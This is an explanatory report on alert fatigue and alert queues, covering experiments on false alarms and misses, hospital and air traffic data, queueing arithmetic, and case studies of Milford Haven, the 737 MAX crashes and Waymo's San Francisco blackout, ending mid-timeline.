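Wickens and Colcombe conclude that compliance fell, but their evidence is mixed. Pilots were about a second slower with the sensitive system when steering was easy, and no slower when it was hard. For single-level alerts, a separate comparison of response times suggested that compliance and reliance had both risen. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in conflict detection. Part of it may have come from pilots waiting, because a possible collision became easier to judge as the aircraft got closer.

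The experiments compared very different systems. The table gives the number of alerts and misses in 80 cases, about half of which were real events.

| Task and system | True alerts | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge, false-alarm-prone | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Gauge, miss-prone | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Air traffic, sensitive | 42 | 16 | 4 |
| Air traffic, balanced | 36 | 10 | 10 |

In the air traffic task, the lower threshold added only six false alarms and removed six misses. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, fell from 78% to just over 70%, so pilots had little reason to distrust the alerts. In the gauge task, the PPV was 56% for the false-alarm-prone system and 100% for the miss-prone one. The false-alarm-prone system also interrupted students nine times as often.

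The miss-prone gauge system was unusual because it never gave a false alarm. Raising a threshold usually leaves some false alarms. The experiment therefore compares two extremes, while the air traffic experiments are closer to the choice designers usually face.

Checking was also much harder in the gauge task, because students had to calculate the safe range and remember it. Without an alert system, students could tell failures from normal readings with a d′ of about 3. The two faulty systems had a d′ of only about 1.4, so they could add little to what the students saw for themselves.

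### Workload and noticeable errors

An experiment with an intermediate mix of errors suggests that workload matters as much as the PPV. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots as each flew a simulated drone (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, 2005). There were ten system failures during the flights. The false-alarm-prone system made three false alarms and one miss, while the miss-prone system made one false alarm and three misses.

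When workload was low, every group detected all the failures. The table shows the results for failures that occurred while the pilot was closely inspecting a target on the ground.

| Alert system | Failures detected | Time to respond | Time before first look at gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| False-alarm-prone | 42% | 23 seconds | 16 seconds |
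| Miss-prone | 58% | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |

Busy pilots detected fewer failures with an alert system prone to false alarms or misses than with no alert system, and false alarms did more harm than misses. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone system looked at the gauges about 11.5 seconds later than those with perfect alerts, and then spent about seven seconds longer examining them. Each pilot faced only a few failures under high workload, so the exact detection percentages are uncertain.

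Misses did more harm than false alarms to the pilots' other work. Pilots found 61% of the small ground targets with the miss-prone system and 75% with the false-alarm-prone one, although the differences among the groups were only marginally significant. They spent almost 19% of their time looking at the gauges with the miss-prone system, compared with 11% with the false-alarm-prone one. The more harmful error overall would depend on whether a system failure or a missed target mattered more.

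The false-alarm-prone system had a PPV of about 75%, close to that of Wickens and Colcombe's sensitive system, which caused little delay, so PPV alone can't explain the different results. The drone pilots were busier when the alerts came. The researchers had also told them to expect more false alarms than misses, which gave them good reason to finish an urgent inspection before responding to an alert.

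False alarms may also harm trust more because people notice them more easily. A person who checks a false alarm sees the mistake at once, but may never learn of a miss. Dixon and colleagues give this as one possible reason false alarms affected both kinds of trust. They also suggest that frequent sounds may have distracted students, or students may have kept looking at the gauge to prepare for the next alert.

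The first of these explanations has some support. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which easy-to-notice misses and false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) made both kinds of error equally noticeable in a simulated drone task, and trust again fell by a similar amount with each. Participants complied more with the miss-prone system and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as the simple theory of compliance and reliance predicts.

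Other tests do not show a consistent difference between false alarms and misses. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) used a simulated baggage-screening task. People found targets faster with a miss-prone aid, but speed and accuracy did not generally differ between the two kinds of error. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people looking for road hazards ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The article also cites a simulator study in which false alarms helped, because people who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed something.

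Dixon and colleagues' result is therefore best read as a finding about frequent false alarms that are hard to check. It does not show that one false alarm generally does more harm than one miss.

### Air traffic controllers at work

The cry-wolf effect is harder to find among professionals doing their normal work. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analyzed radar records surrounding 495 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close together. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

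Controllers at centers with more false alarms left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by the same team on 497 alerts from five centers, also found that the centers with more false alarms did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

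Controllers have several advantages over the students in the experiments. They already watch the aircraft on radar, so checking an alert takes little effort, and more than half of these alerts were true. Controllers relied more on the alerts when a conflict was hard to visualize. The study compared centers instead of assigning false-alarm rates at random, so differences in staff or traffic could have hidden a small effect.

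The result may not apply where almost every alert is false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* examined 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace, of which 313 were false. The PPV was therefore less than 1%, far below that in the 2009 study. At that level, controllers might reasonably stop treating an alert as evidence of danger.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which used data from several kinds of US air traffic facilities, reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route centers were nuisances.

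The estimates were based on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when air traffic controllers responded. A lack of response therefore counted as evidence that an alert was unnecessary, whereas hospital researchers often treat it as a sign of alert fatigue. Telling which interpretation is right requires knowing what happened to the aircraft or patient.

### Three causes of alert fatigue

People use "alert fatigue" for at least three different problems. In reasoned discounting, supervisors respond less because they have learned that few alerts are true or useful. In overload, they have too many alerts or other tasks to give each alert proper attention. In habituation, repetition makes an alert less noticeable, even if its PPV and the workload stay the same.

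| Cause | Change that should restore responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoned discounting | A higher PPV or more useful alerts |
| Overload | Fewer alerts, less other work or more staff |
| Habituation | A new sound, a new appearance or a break from the alert |

Manzey and colleagues' experiments separate two of these causes fairly well. In the first experiment, students knew the PPV and had only one other task, yet many still ignored nearly all the low-PPV alerts, which suggests they had reasoned that the alerts weren't worth checking. In the fourth experiment, adding another task made people ignore alerts that participants in the second experiment had checked at the same PPV, which points to overload.

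The two causes can also work together. A busy person gives up more by stopping to check, so it may be reasonable for them to check only the more believable alerts. Retraining them to pay attention would do little good if they don't have time to check.

Nurses describe a similar calculation in *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*. They said false alarms kept them busy checking monitors and were hard to tell from true ones. Some ignored the alarms, and observers saw nurses set extreme thresholds or switch the alarms off. These are understandable ways to save time, but they also remove the warning when a child's condition gets worse.

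Some people disregard alerts without feeling fatigued by them. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said staff did not rely on their record system's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Another described opening a patient's chart and dismissing the reminder that appeared, because the task was not a priority at that moment. Showing such a reminder at a better time might help, even if its information is already correct.

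Questionnaires about stress and records of ignored alerts measure different things, because a nurse may feel exhausted and still answer every alert. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of published research, links alarm fatigue to mistrust, slow responses, frustration and burnout, although one of the studies it covers found no significant association with burnout.

### What hospital records can separate

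*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct hospital test of these explanations. It used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who had received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions or allergies.

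The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was about 30% less likely to accept any one of them. If a clinician's acceptance rate fell from 20% of three reminders per visit to 14% of four, the average number accepted would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 per visit, so the extra reminder could produce no extra care. However, the study compared different clinicians, so it does not prove that adding a reminder would have this effect on any one of them.

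Acceptance was also lower when more of the reminders were repeats, by about 10% for each increase of five percentage points in their share. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, sent to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits per year made no clear difference, but annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician is when an alert appears.

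Ancker and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of overload. The effect of repeats could equally reflect sound judgment, because a clinician who has decided that a reminder does not apply to a patient has good reason to reject it again. Clinicians rejected 88% of repeats after rejecting the first reminder. They rejected 52% even after accepting the first one, perhaps because they had already dealt with the matter.

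To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If repetition alone made clinicians respond less, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, and later in the season more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and the clinicians had already received thousands of other alerts. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation could explain the decline, but clinicians may also have learned which kinds of patient were unlikely to join.

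Two other studies they describe more clearly support overload as the explanation. In a randomized trial of public health messages, each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. In a review of drug interaction warnings, experts judged which rejections of the warnings were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate rejections was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. Because the experts excluded justified rejections, this result is much harder to explain as reasoned discounting.

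The wider hospital evidence is mostly unfavorable to frequent alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and 4 mixed effects. A trial that removed false alarms from randomly chosen wards could help explain the negative effects, especially if it also measured responses to true alerts and harm to patients. If staff immediately began to answer more true alerts, overload would be a likely cause of their earlier misses. A gradual improvement would suggest that they were learning to trust the alerts again.

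### Why override and approval rates can mislead

In the studies that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts, meaning that they rejected the alert and continued. Many overrides are correct, because the clinician has information about the patient that the software lacks. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, though both groups accepted fewer than 1%. Differences in pharmacology training may explain part of that gap, so a higher override rate does not necessarily mean greater fatigue.

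A falling override rate is also weak evidence of recovery. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital whose pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. Suppose pharmacists overrode 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 of those 93. They would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without paying any more attention. The removal could still be worthwhile, because it would save 50 interruptions.

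Security analysts can have good reason to dismiss an even larger share of alerts. In one of the sets that Uetz and colleagues used to test risk-based alerting, only 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. An analyst who investigated perfectly would dismiss 99.5% of them, but one who dismissed the same share at random would miss almost every attack.

Approval requests from AI agents raise the same problem in reverse, because users usually say yes. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's account of how it built Claude Code's auto mode, and 97% according to its later announcement. Either rate could result from careful or careless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful user might refuse all 20 and another 50 that are harmless, approving 93%. A user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 19 of the harmful ones.

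To tell these users apart, an organization needs to know which requests were harmful and which ones users refused. It can then compare the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. A drop in both rates suggests that users have become more willing to approve everything. If the two rates move closer together, users are distinguishing harmful from harmless requests less well.

The same comparison works for hospital and security alerts. To identify the cause of a decline, the organization also has to record the PPV, the workload and how often each person has seen the alert. It may have to add test cases because real events are rare. But if people notice many test cases, they may start paying more attention than usual, and the test will overestimate how well they respond to real events.

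## What supervisors do when alerts overlap

Even a supervisor who trusts every alert can work on only one or two at a time, so alerts that arrive close together form a queue. How long each one waits depends mainly on how busy the supervisor already is.

### How quickly a queue grows

In queueing theory, ρ (rho) is the share of time a supervisor spends handling alerts. It equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time. If alerts take two minutes each and one arrives every four minutes on average, ρ is 50%.

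The simplest model has one supervisor, alerts that arrive at random, and handling times that vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. The average wait follows in three steps:

1. A new alert waits for every alert ahead of it, so the average wait is the average number of alerts present multiplied by the handling time.
2. The average number present is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each alert stays, which is its wait plus its own handling time.
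3. Since the arrival rate multiplied by the handling time is ρ, the wait equals ρ × (wait + handling time).

Solving for the wait gives

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × handling time

| Share of time busy (ρ) | Average wait, in handling times | Average wait if an alert takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 38 minutes |

If a supervisor is busy 90% of the time, only about 6% more alerts will raise that to 95% and double the time alerts wait. If every alert took the same time to handle, the waits would be half as long but would still double.

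In the worked example, each check takes two minutes. At a threshold of 1.8, the 41 alerts keep the supervisor busy 17% of the time and wait about 25 seconds on average. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 produces four times as many alerts (165), which occupy 69% of the supervisor's time and wait about 4.4 minutes on average, more than ten times as long. True alerts wait along with the false alarms, so with a more sensitive threshold, the system can detect an event sooner and the supervisor can still respond to it later.

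When alerts require more than 100% of the supervisor's time, the backlog grows until arrivals slow down. The standard formula gives a threshold of 0.6 for a surge of real events. At that threshold, 339 alerts arrive in an eight-hour shift and require more than 11 hours of work, so the supervisor ends the shift with about 99 alerts waiting. Even if the alert rate then returns to normal, clearing them takes another four hours.

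Only work that keeps the supervisor from handling other alerts counts toward ρ. Hollifield divides the response to an alert into noticing, investigating, deciding, acting and checking whether the action worked, and notes that supervisors can do some of these steps for several alerts at once. Someone who has opened a valve can investigate the next alert while the tank drains. This may be why supervisors in simulated emergencies spent only about 49 seconds on each alert, although a process can take ten minutes to recover.

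The usual threshold for an alarm flood is ten alerts in ten minutes. If each alert took 49 seconds to handle, that rate would keep a supervisor busy 82% of the time, and the average wait would be about 3.6 minutes. With twelve alerts in ten minutes, the supervisor would be busy 98% of the time, and the average wait would approach 40 minutes if that rate lasted for many hours. Hollifield thinks people can keep up with ten alerts in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alerts are simple.

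### What a different order can change

Ranking the queue changes which alerts wait but not how much work the supervisor has. If three alerts arrive together and each takes two minutes to handle, the supervisor starts one immediately and the others wait two and four minutes, whatever the order.

Ranking is still very useful when few alerts have top priority. Suppose a supervisor is busy 90% of the time, finishes each alert before starting another, and always takes top-priority alerts first. If 10% of alerts have top priority, they wait about one handling time on average, instead of the nine they would wait without ranking, while the others wait 9.9. If half of the alerts have top priority, they wait 1.6 handling times and the others wait 16.4. The average wait over all alerts is nine handling times in both cases.

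Handling the quickest alerts first reduces the average wait because fewer alerts wait behind a long one. It doesn't shorten the total working time, though, and an alert that needs a long response may wait until it is too late.

### When one cause triggers many alerts

These formulas assume that alerts arrive independently. Suppose a company has 100 driverless cars, and each needs two minutes of a supervisor's help once every ten hours on average. If their alerts are independent, one supervisor is busy a third of the time, and the average wait is one minute. The chance that five or more cars send alerts within a given two-minute period is about 1 in 40,000, so a second supervisor might seem unnecessary.

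Suppose a storm causes 50 of the cars to need help at once. One supervisor would take 100 minutes to help them all, and the cars would wait 49 minutes on average and 98 at most. To start helping every car within two minutes, the company would need 25 supervisors, although normal demand would not keep even one busy full time.

Such a storm barely changes the average alert rate. If one comes once in 1,000 hours, it adds 50 requests to the usual 10,000, an increase of 0.5%. A company that plans its staffing from the average, or from a record that includes no storm, will have far too few people when one comes.

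A larger fleet doesn't solve the problem either. If faults are independent, 400 cars produce four times as many requests on average as 100 cars, but the random variation only doubles, so a larger team needs less spare capacity per car. But a storm that affects half the fleet now produces 200 requests at once. Sharing supervisors between cities helps more, as long as the cities don't have the same storm, software fault or network failure. The San Francisco blackout was a shared cause of this kind for Waymo's cars.

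Dividing the work between roles can leave someone free to watch the whole queue. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes a control center in which a fleet manager ranks the requests and passes them to remote operators, who each handle one vehicle at a time. It cites Dix and colleagues, who argue that nobody can both help one vehicle and keep an overview of a fleet, because each task requires a detailed understanding of a different situation. In a small fleet, one person might hold both roles and would then lose the overview whenever a car needed help.

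Wolf and colleagues also assume that a vehicle in trouble always stops safely by itself. Long waits are tolerable under that assumption, but they are much more dangerous if the stopped cars block an ambulance or if the alerts come from patients.

### How people cope with a backlog

People under pressure change how they work, which can shorten the queue of alerts or make it worse. Simple queueing models leave this out, since in them the supervisor works the same way however long the queue gets.

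One common response to overlapping alerts is to fix on a single one. According to research cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental resources and narrow attention, so that responses come late or in the wrong order. Staying with one alert is often sensible, since finishing a task avoids the effort of returning to it. It becomes dangerous when a later alert matters more or the supervisor has misunderstood the first one.

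Switching between alerts also takes time, because the supervisor has to remember or rediscover what was happening. Suppose that, on average, alerts take two minutes to handle and arrive every two and a half minutes. The supervisor is then busy 80% of the time, and alerts wait an average of eight minutes. If interruptions add 20 seconds to each alert, the supervisor is busy 93% of the time and the average wait rises to about 33 minutes. The 20 seconds is an assumption, but the example shows that a small delay from switching can greatly increase waits when the supervisor is already busy.

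The same arithmetic explains why supervisors shorten their checks. If the supervisor spends one minute on each alert instead of two, the average wait falls from eight minutes to 40 seconds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more mistakes the shorter check causes. Bartolucci and Vivo's model of reviewers, described earlier, implies the same incentive: checking should become lighter as the queue causes more harm.

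Silencing an alert without reading it takes this further. It stops the noise, which may help the supervisor think, but it also removes the reminder that an alert still needs attention. In a severe flood of alerts, supervisors may not have time to do anything else. Hollifield notes that supervisors who get more alerts than they can handle have to ignore some, and that plant managers then can't be sure the supervisors are ignoring the right ones. In one of his examples, supervisors probably missed almost 21,000 alerts in eight weeks, or about 375 a day.

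Batching, or handling several alerts together, can reduce the total work. In the storm example, a supervisor who spends ten minutes finding out what is wrong and then sends all 50 cars the same instruction saves an hour and a half. But if one of those cars has stopped because a person is lying in front of it, the shared instruction could be fatal. Batching is therefore safest when the shared action, such as telling every car to stay where it is, does little harm if one case is different.

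### Remote drivers with up to four requests

Most evidence about overlapping alerts comes from accidents or from experiments that varied the alert rate. An experiment that controls the number of simultaneous requests can show the effect of overlap more directly. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment for remote driving in *Introducing ROADS*, and wrote that the number of requests one operator can handle had not been well studied.

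In one simulation, automated cars reached road works that they could not drive through on their own. Twenty-three people, average age 24, guided them using a mouse and keyboard. One to four cars sent help requests at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. One car filled the main view. Participants could watch a second car at the side without steering it, and the others stayed in a list.

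Participants guided the cars by drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for the car to connect, or choosing one of up to three suggested paths. Each person tried each method once with each number of cars, for 30 requests in all. The software could show seven requests at a time, but the researchers stopped at four because four were already very demanding in pilot tests.

| Requests at once | Workload rating (20-point scale) | Total lane deviation | Lane deviation per car |
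|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 168 | 168 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 355 | 178 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 566 | 189 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 686 | 171 |

Guidance became somewhat less precise when requests overlapped, but it did not get steadily worse with each added request. Lane deviation, the cars' distance from the middle of a lane added up ten times a second, quadrupled between one request and four, but only because there were four times as many cars. A separate measure, which compared cars at the same point on the road, was 17% worse with two requests than with one, 34% worse with three and 25% worse with four.

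Overlap had a clearer effect on the cars that nobody was helping. Stopped cars waited longer and participants missed more requests as the number of simultaneous requests rose. Both problems were worst when participants had to draw the paths.

With several requests, participants spent about 60% of their viewing time on the main car and 30% on the second one. They spent only a few percent on the list, even with four requests. This is consistent with people losing track of a queue while working on one case, but these participants also had little reason to study the list because every car had much the same problem.

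The method of guidance affected workload about as much as the number of cars did. The average workload rating was 9.7 for drawing paths and 6.1 for choosing them, a difference of 3.7 points. Going from one request to four added 4.0 points. At the normal zoom level, participants had to draw at least ten paths to get one car through the road works, but had to choose only three. Less work per request lowers ρ, so a better interface can shorten a queue even if the alert threshold stays the same.

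Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three requests at once may be a suitable range. They narrow this to two, saying that satisfaction was highest with two requests. But they describe lower satisfaction scores as better, and on that scale two requests scored significantly worse than one, so satisfaction is a poor reason to prefer two.

The test also left out much of what makes degraded conditions hard. The video had no delay, there was always a good path to choose, every request was real, and nobody worked under pressure for longer than two minutes at a time. In heavy rain, the suggested paths might be wrong for every car. Supervisors would then have to check more before choosing one, just as requests became more frequent.

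### Alerts that compete for the same few seconds

A system that describes one problem aloud in full may have no time to mention the next. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether shorter and more selective alerts would help, using 114 participants who each monitored four simulated drones.

The screen showed 24 numbers, such as battery level and altitude, which changed every 2.25 seconds. No color or flashing marked a dangerous value. In each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four values became critical, and participants had to click on them. Before each scene, they received a briefing that covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. Each person went through 20 scenes.

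For 56 participants, a voice assistant announced each problem in full, in the order the problems began. Once it had used up its speaking time, it only beeped. The other 58 had an assistant that used a model of what the participant already knew to choose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. It might say "battery low" to someone who expected drone 3's battery to fail, and add the drone's number for someone who did not.

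| Result | Full alerts in order | Selected alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All problems detected | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Detected when the briefing covered few problems | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Detected when the briefing covered most problems | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Late problems announced | 0% | 83.2% |
| Late problems detected | 47.3% | 89.5% |

The difference for well-briefed participants was small and could be due to chance. For the others it was substantial, and the late problems explain much of it. The assistant that worked in order spent its time on early problems, some of which participants had already found. It announced 38% of the problems missing from the briefings, while the selective assistant announced 94%.

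Participants understood the short alerts nearly as well as the full ones. They clicked on a problem that matched the alert 95.3% of the time with short alerts and 97.9% with full alerts. After a short alert ended, they needed about 0.6 seconds longer to work out what it meant than they did after a full one. But the short alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average instead of 2.8, so participants reached the right value about half a second sooner.

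When the vague alert "battery low" applied to two drones, participants found both 70% of the time. One vague message could therefore draw attention to two problems, but less reliably than two full messages would have.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of problems, the timing and the wording all changed together, so the result does not show that shorter wording caused the gain. An assistant that used full sentences but skipped problems the person already knew about might have worked just as well. The study is still good evidence that announcing alerts in the order they occur is a poor rule when there isn't time for all of them.

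A supervisor's knowledge would also be harder to track in a real system. In the study, the briefings were fixed and gave participants nearly all of their knowledge. A control room system might record an earlier alert as read when the supervisor had silenced it unread. It would then shorten or skip the next message when the supervisor most needed it in full. The assistants in the study also never gave a false alarm.

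The group that caught more problems did not have a better picture of the situation. When asked after each scene which values had become critical, the two groups were about equally accurate. One participant said of the alerts that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Forgetting matters little if the supervisor can resolve each problem with a click, but a supervisor who has to brief the next shift needs to remember more.

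### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, and a fire broke out in one of them. The supervisors spent the next few hours trying to avoid shutting down another unit, which turned heavy oil into lighter products.

A valve that should have let liquid out of that unit's equipment was shut, but the control system showed it as open. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists this false indication among the failures that led to the accident. Liquid kept flowing in until it backed up into the pipework that carries waste gas to be burned. A pipe broke, and the escaping liquid and vapor exploded early in the afternoon, about five hours after the storm.

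Alerts arrived throughout those hours and were most frequent at the end. In the last 11 minutes, the two supervisors received 275 alerts, or one every two to three seconds. At 49 seconds per alert, they could have responded properly to about 27 between them, and responding to all 275 would have taken about 20 people. Even if the two had split the alerts evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to notice, read and silence each one.

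According to HSE, the supervisors responded less effectively because there were too many alerts. HSE also criticizes the screens, which gave no overview of the process, and the decision to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. These failures made one another worse. With a good overview, the supervisors might have noticed that liquid was entering but not leaving. Because the unit kept running, alerts also accumulated for hours.

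Better ranking might have moved a few important alerts to the top of the list, but the shut valve could not have been among them, because the system had recorded it as open. To find the fault, the supervisors needed time to compare conflicting readings, and the alerts took up that time.

### The 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. A false reading from a single sensor could activate it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

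The pilots could stop the nose-down movements by following the "runaway stabilizer" procedure, which includes turning off the motor with two cutout switches. But the faulty sensor also set off several other alerts first. The table shows the order of events on the Lion Air flight, with times in minutes and seconds after the nose lifted off the runway.

| Time | What the pilots saw, heard or felt | What they did |
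|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's control column begins to shake, a warning of a stall | Continue the takeoff |
| 0:09 | Message that the two airspeed readings disagree | The first officer reports it and asks what the problem is |
| 0:37 | Message that the two altitude readings disagree | The first officer reports it; the captain acknowledges |
| 1:02 | Shaking and messages continue | The captain asks for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed; the first officer does not respond |
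| 1:58 | First automatic nose-down movement, lasting ten seconds | The captain moves the nose back up |
| 2:25 | Spoken warning of low airspeed | The captain asks for the emergency steps again; the first officer asks which ones |
| 3:56 | Shaking and messages continue | The first officer cannot find the airspeed checklist |
| 4:42 | Shaking and messages continue | The first officer finds the checklist and starts reading it |
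| 4:52 | MCAS begins a series of more than 20 nose-down movements | The captain counters them while the first officer reads and answers the radio |
| 10:13 | Nose-down movements continue | The captain hands over control; the first officer counters the last few movements only partly |

The crew worked on the problem shown in the messages. The airspeed readings did disagree, so looking for the airspeed checklist was reasonable, but it could not stop the nose-down movements. There was no message about those movements, and the crew never used the cutout switches. Air traffic controllers also gave the first officer several new headings while he was reading.

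The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. That crew also felt the shaking and received the disagreement messages, and they countered several nose-down movements before the captain noticed the pattern and turned off the motor. They then completed three checklists, including the one for airspeed, and flew to their destination. The right response was therefore possible despite the alerts, although that crew did not find it immediately either.

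On the Ethiopian flight, the control column began to shake shortly after takeoff, the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a general caution light came on. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly countered this movement and fully countered a second. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them to turn off the trim motor, but the nose was still trimmed downward and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after their last attempt to raise it.

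This crew identified the right procedure within a few movements and still lost the aircraft, so confusion over alerts only partly explains the second crash. The design allowed one bad sensor to create a situation that was hard to recover from even after the pilots had recognized it.

Boeing had assumed that crews would react much faster and deal with a malfunction correctly within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), which summarizes the Indonesian investigation. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the nose move down as MCAS would. But it had not simulated the sensor fault behind the movement, so the test pilots had no shaking column or disagreement messages to distract them.

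The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses did not adequately account for multiple alerts. It recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that a fault could produce when they assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly. US rules already required alerts to be easy to detect and understand when several come at once, but the NTSB said the official guidance didn't tell manufacturers how to take multiple alerts into account when judging pilots' responses.

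The NTSB based these findings on preliminary information, and its chairman stressed that the report did not analyze the pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The final Indonesian report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, did analyze them and found that the crew could not effectively manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS movements and the radio calls. It attributed this to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in flying, using checklists and communicating that had shown up in the pilots' training.

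Changing a threshold would have done little to help these crews. The airspeed readings really did differ by a large amount, so a less sensitive disagreement alert would probably still have gone off. The pilots had no way to see that one sensor had caused all the alerts and that they needed to deal with the nose-down movements first. The NTSB compares this with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of messages did not help the crew realize that ice had blocked the airspeed sensors.

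For such cases, the NTSB recommended diagnostic tools that show pilots which action has the highest priority. These tools would replace several partial messages with one instruction, which could save the minutes that the Lion Air crew spent on a checklist. But they would have to work out the cause from readings that include the faulty one. If a tool chose the wrong action, pilots would have fewer other alerts to make them doubt the instruction.

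## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. Late in the afternoon, the cars sent requests for help faster than the company's remote staff could answer them, and some cars stood at dark intersections while their requests were pending.

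Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in written answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services. The commission was then considering new rules for these services. This gave Waymo a reason to present the evening favorably, so its explanations deserve more caution than the counts it reported.

### Why the cars asked and waited

Waymo's cars can treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the blackout, Waymo explained that it had adopted these confirmation requests out of caution in its early days on the road, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

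Waymo wrote in its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who was investigating remote assistance, that a car in an ambiguous situation requests more context from a remote agent even if it could confidently proceed. This amounts to a low alert threshold. Wrongly entering an intersection could kill someone, whereas a needless request takes a few seconds of an agent's time when the fleet is small.

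On an ordinary day, needless requests do little harm because the cars settle the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. During the blackout, cars at some dark signals stayed put until an agent answered, so each needless request there held up the car, the traffic behind it and the other requests in the queue. Needless requests therefore did more harm as more cars asked for help, but the threshold for asking did not change.

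The cars also had no good option when agents took a long time to answer. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose their connection to the agents, but a slow answer is different from a lost connection. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if no agent responds for any reason, its truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Such a maneuver is easier on a freeway with a shoulder than in a jammed city intersection.

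Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, thinks the wait raises doubts about how independent the cars are. Engineers class Waymo's system as "level 4", meaning that it can reach a safe state without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car pausing in a live traffic lane, as no human driver would, arguably belongs at level 3, where the system may need a person to take over.

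### From noon to night

| Time on December 20 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts to bring some cars back because its own facilities have power failures |
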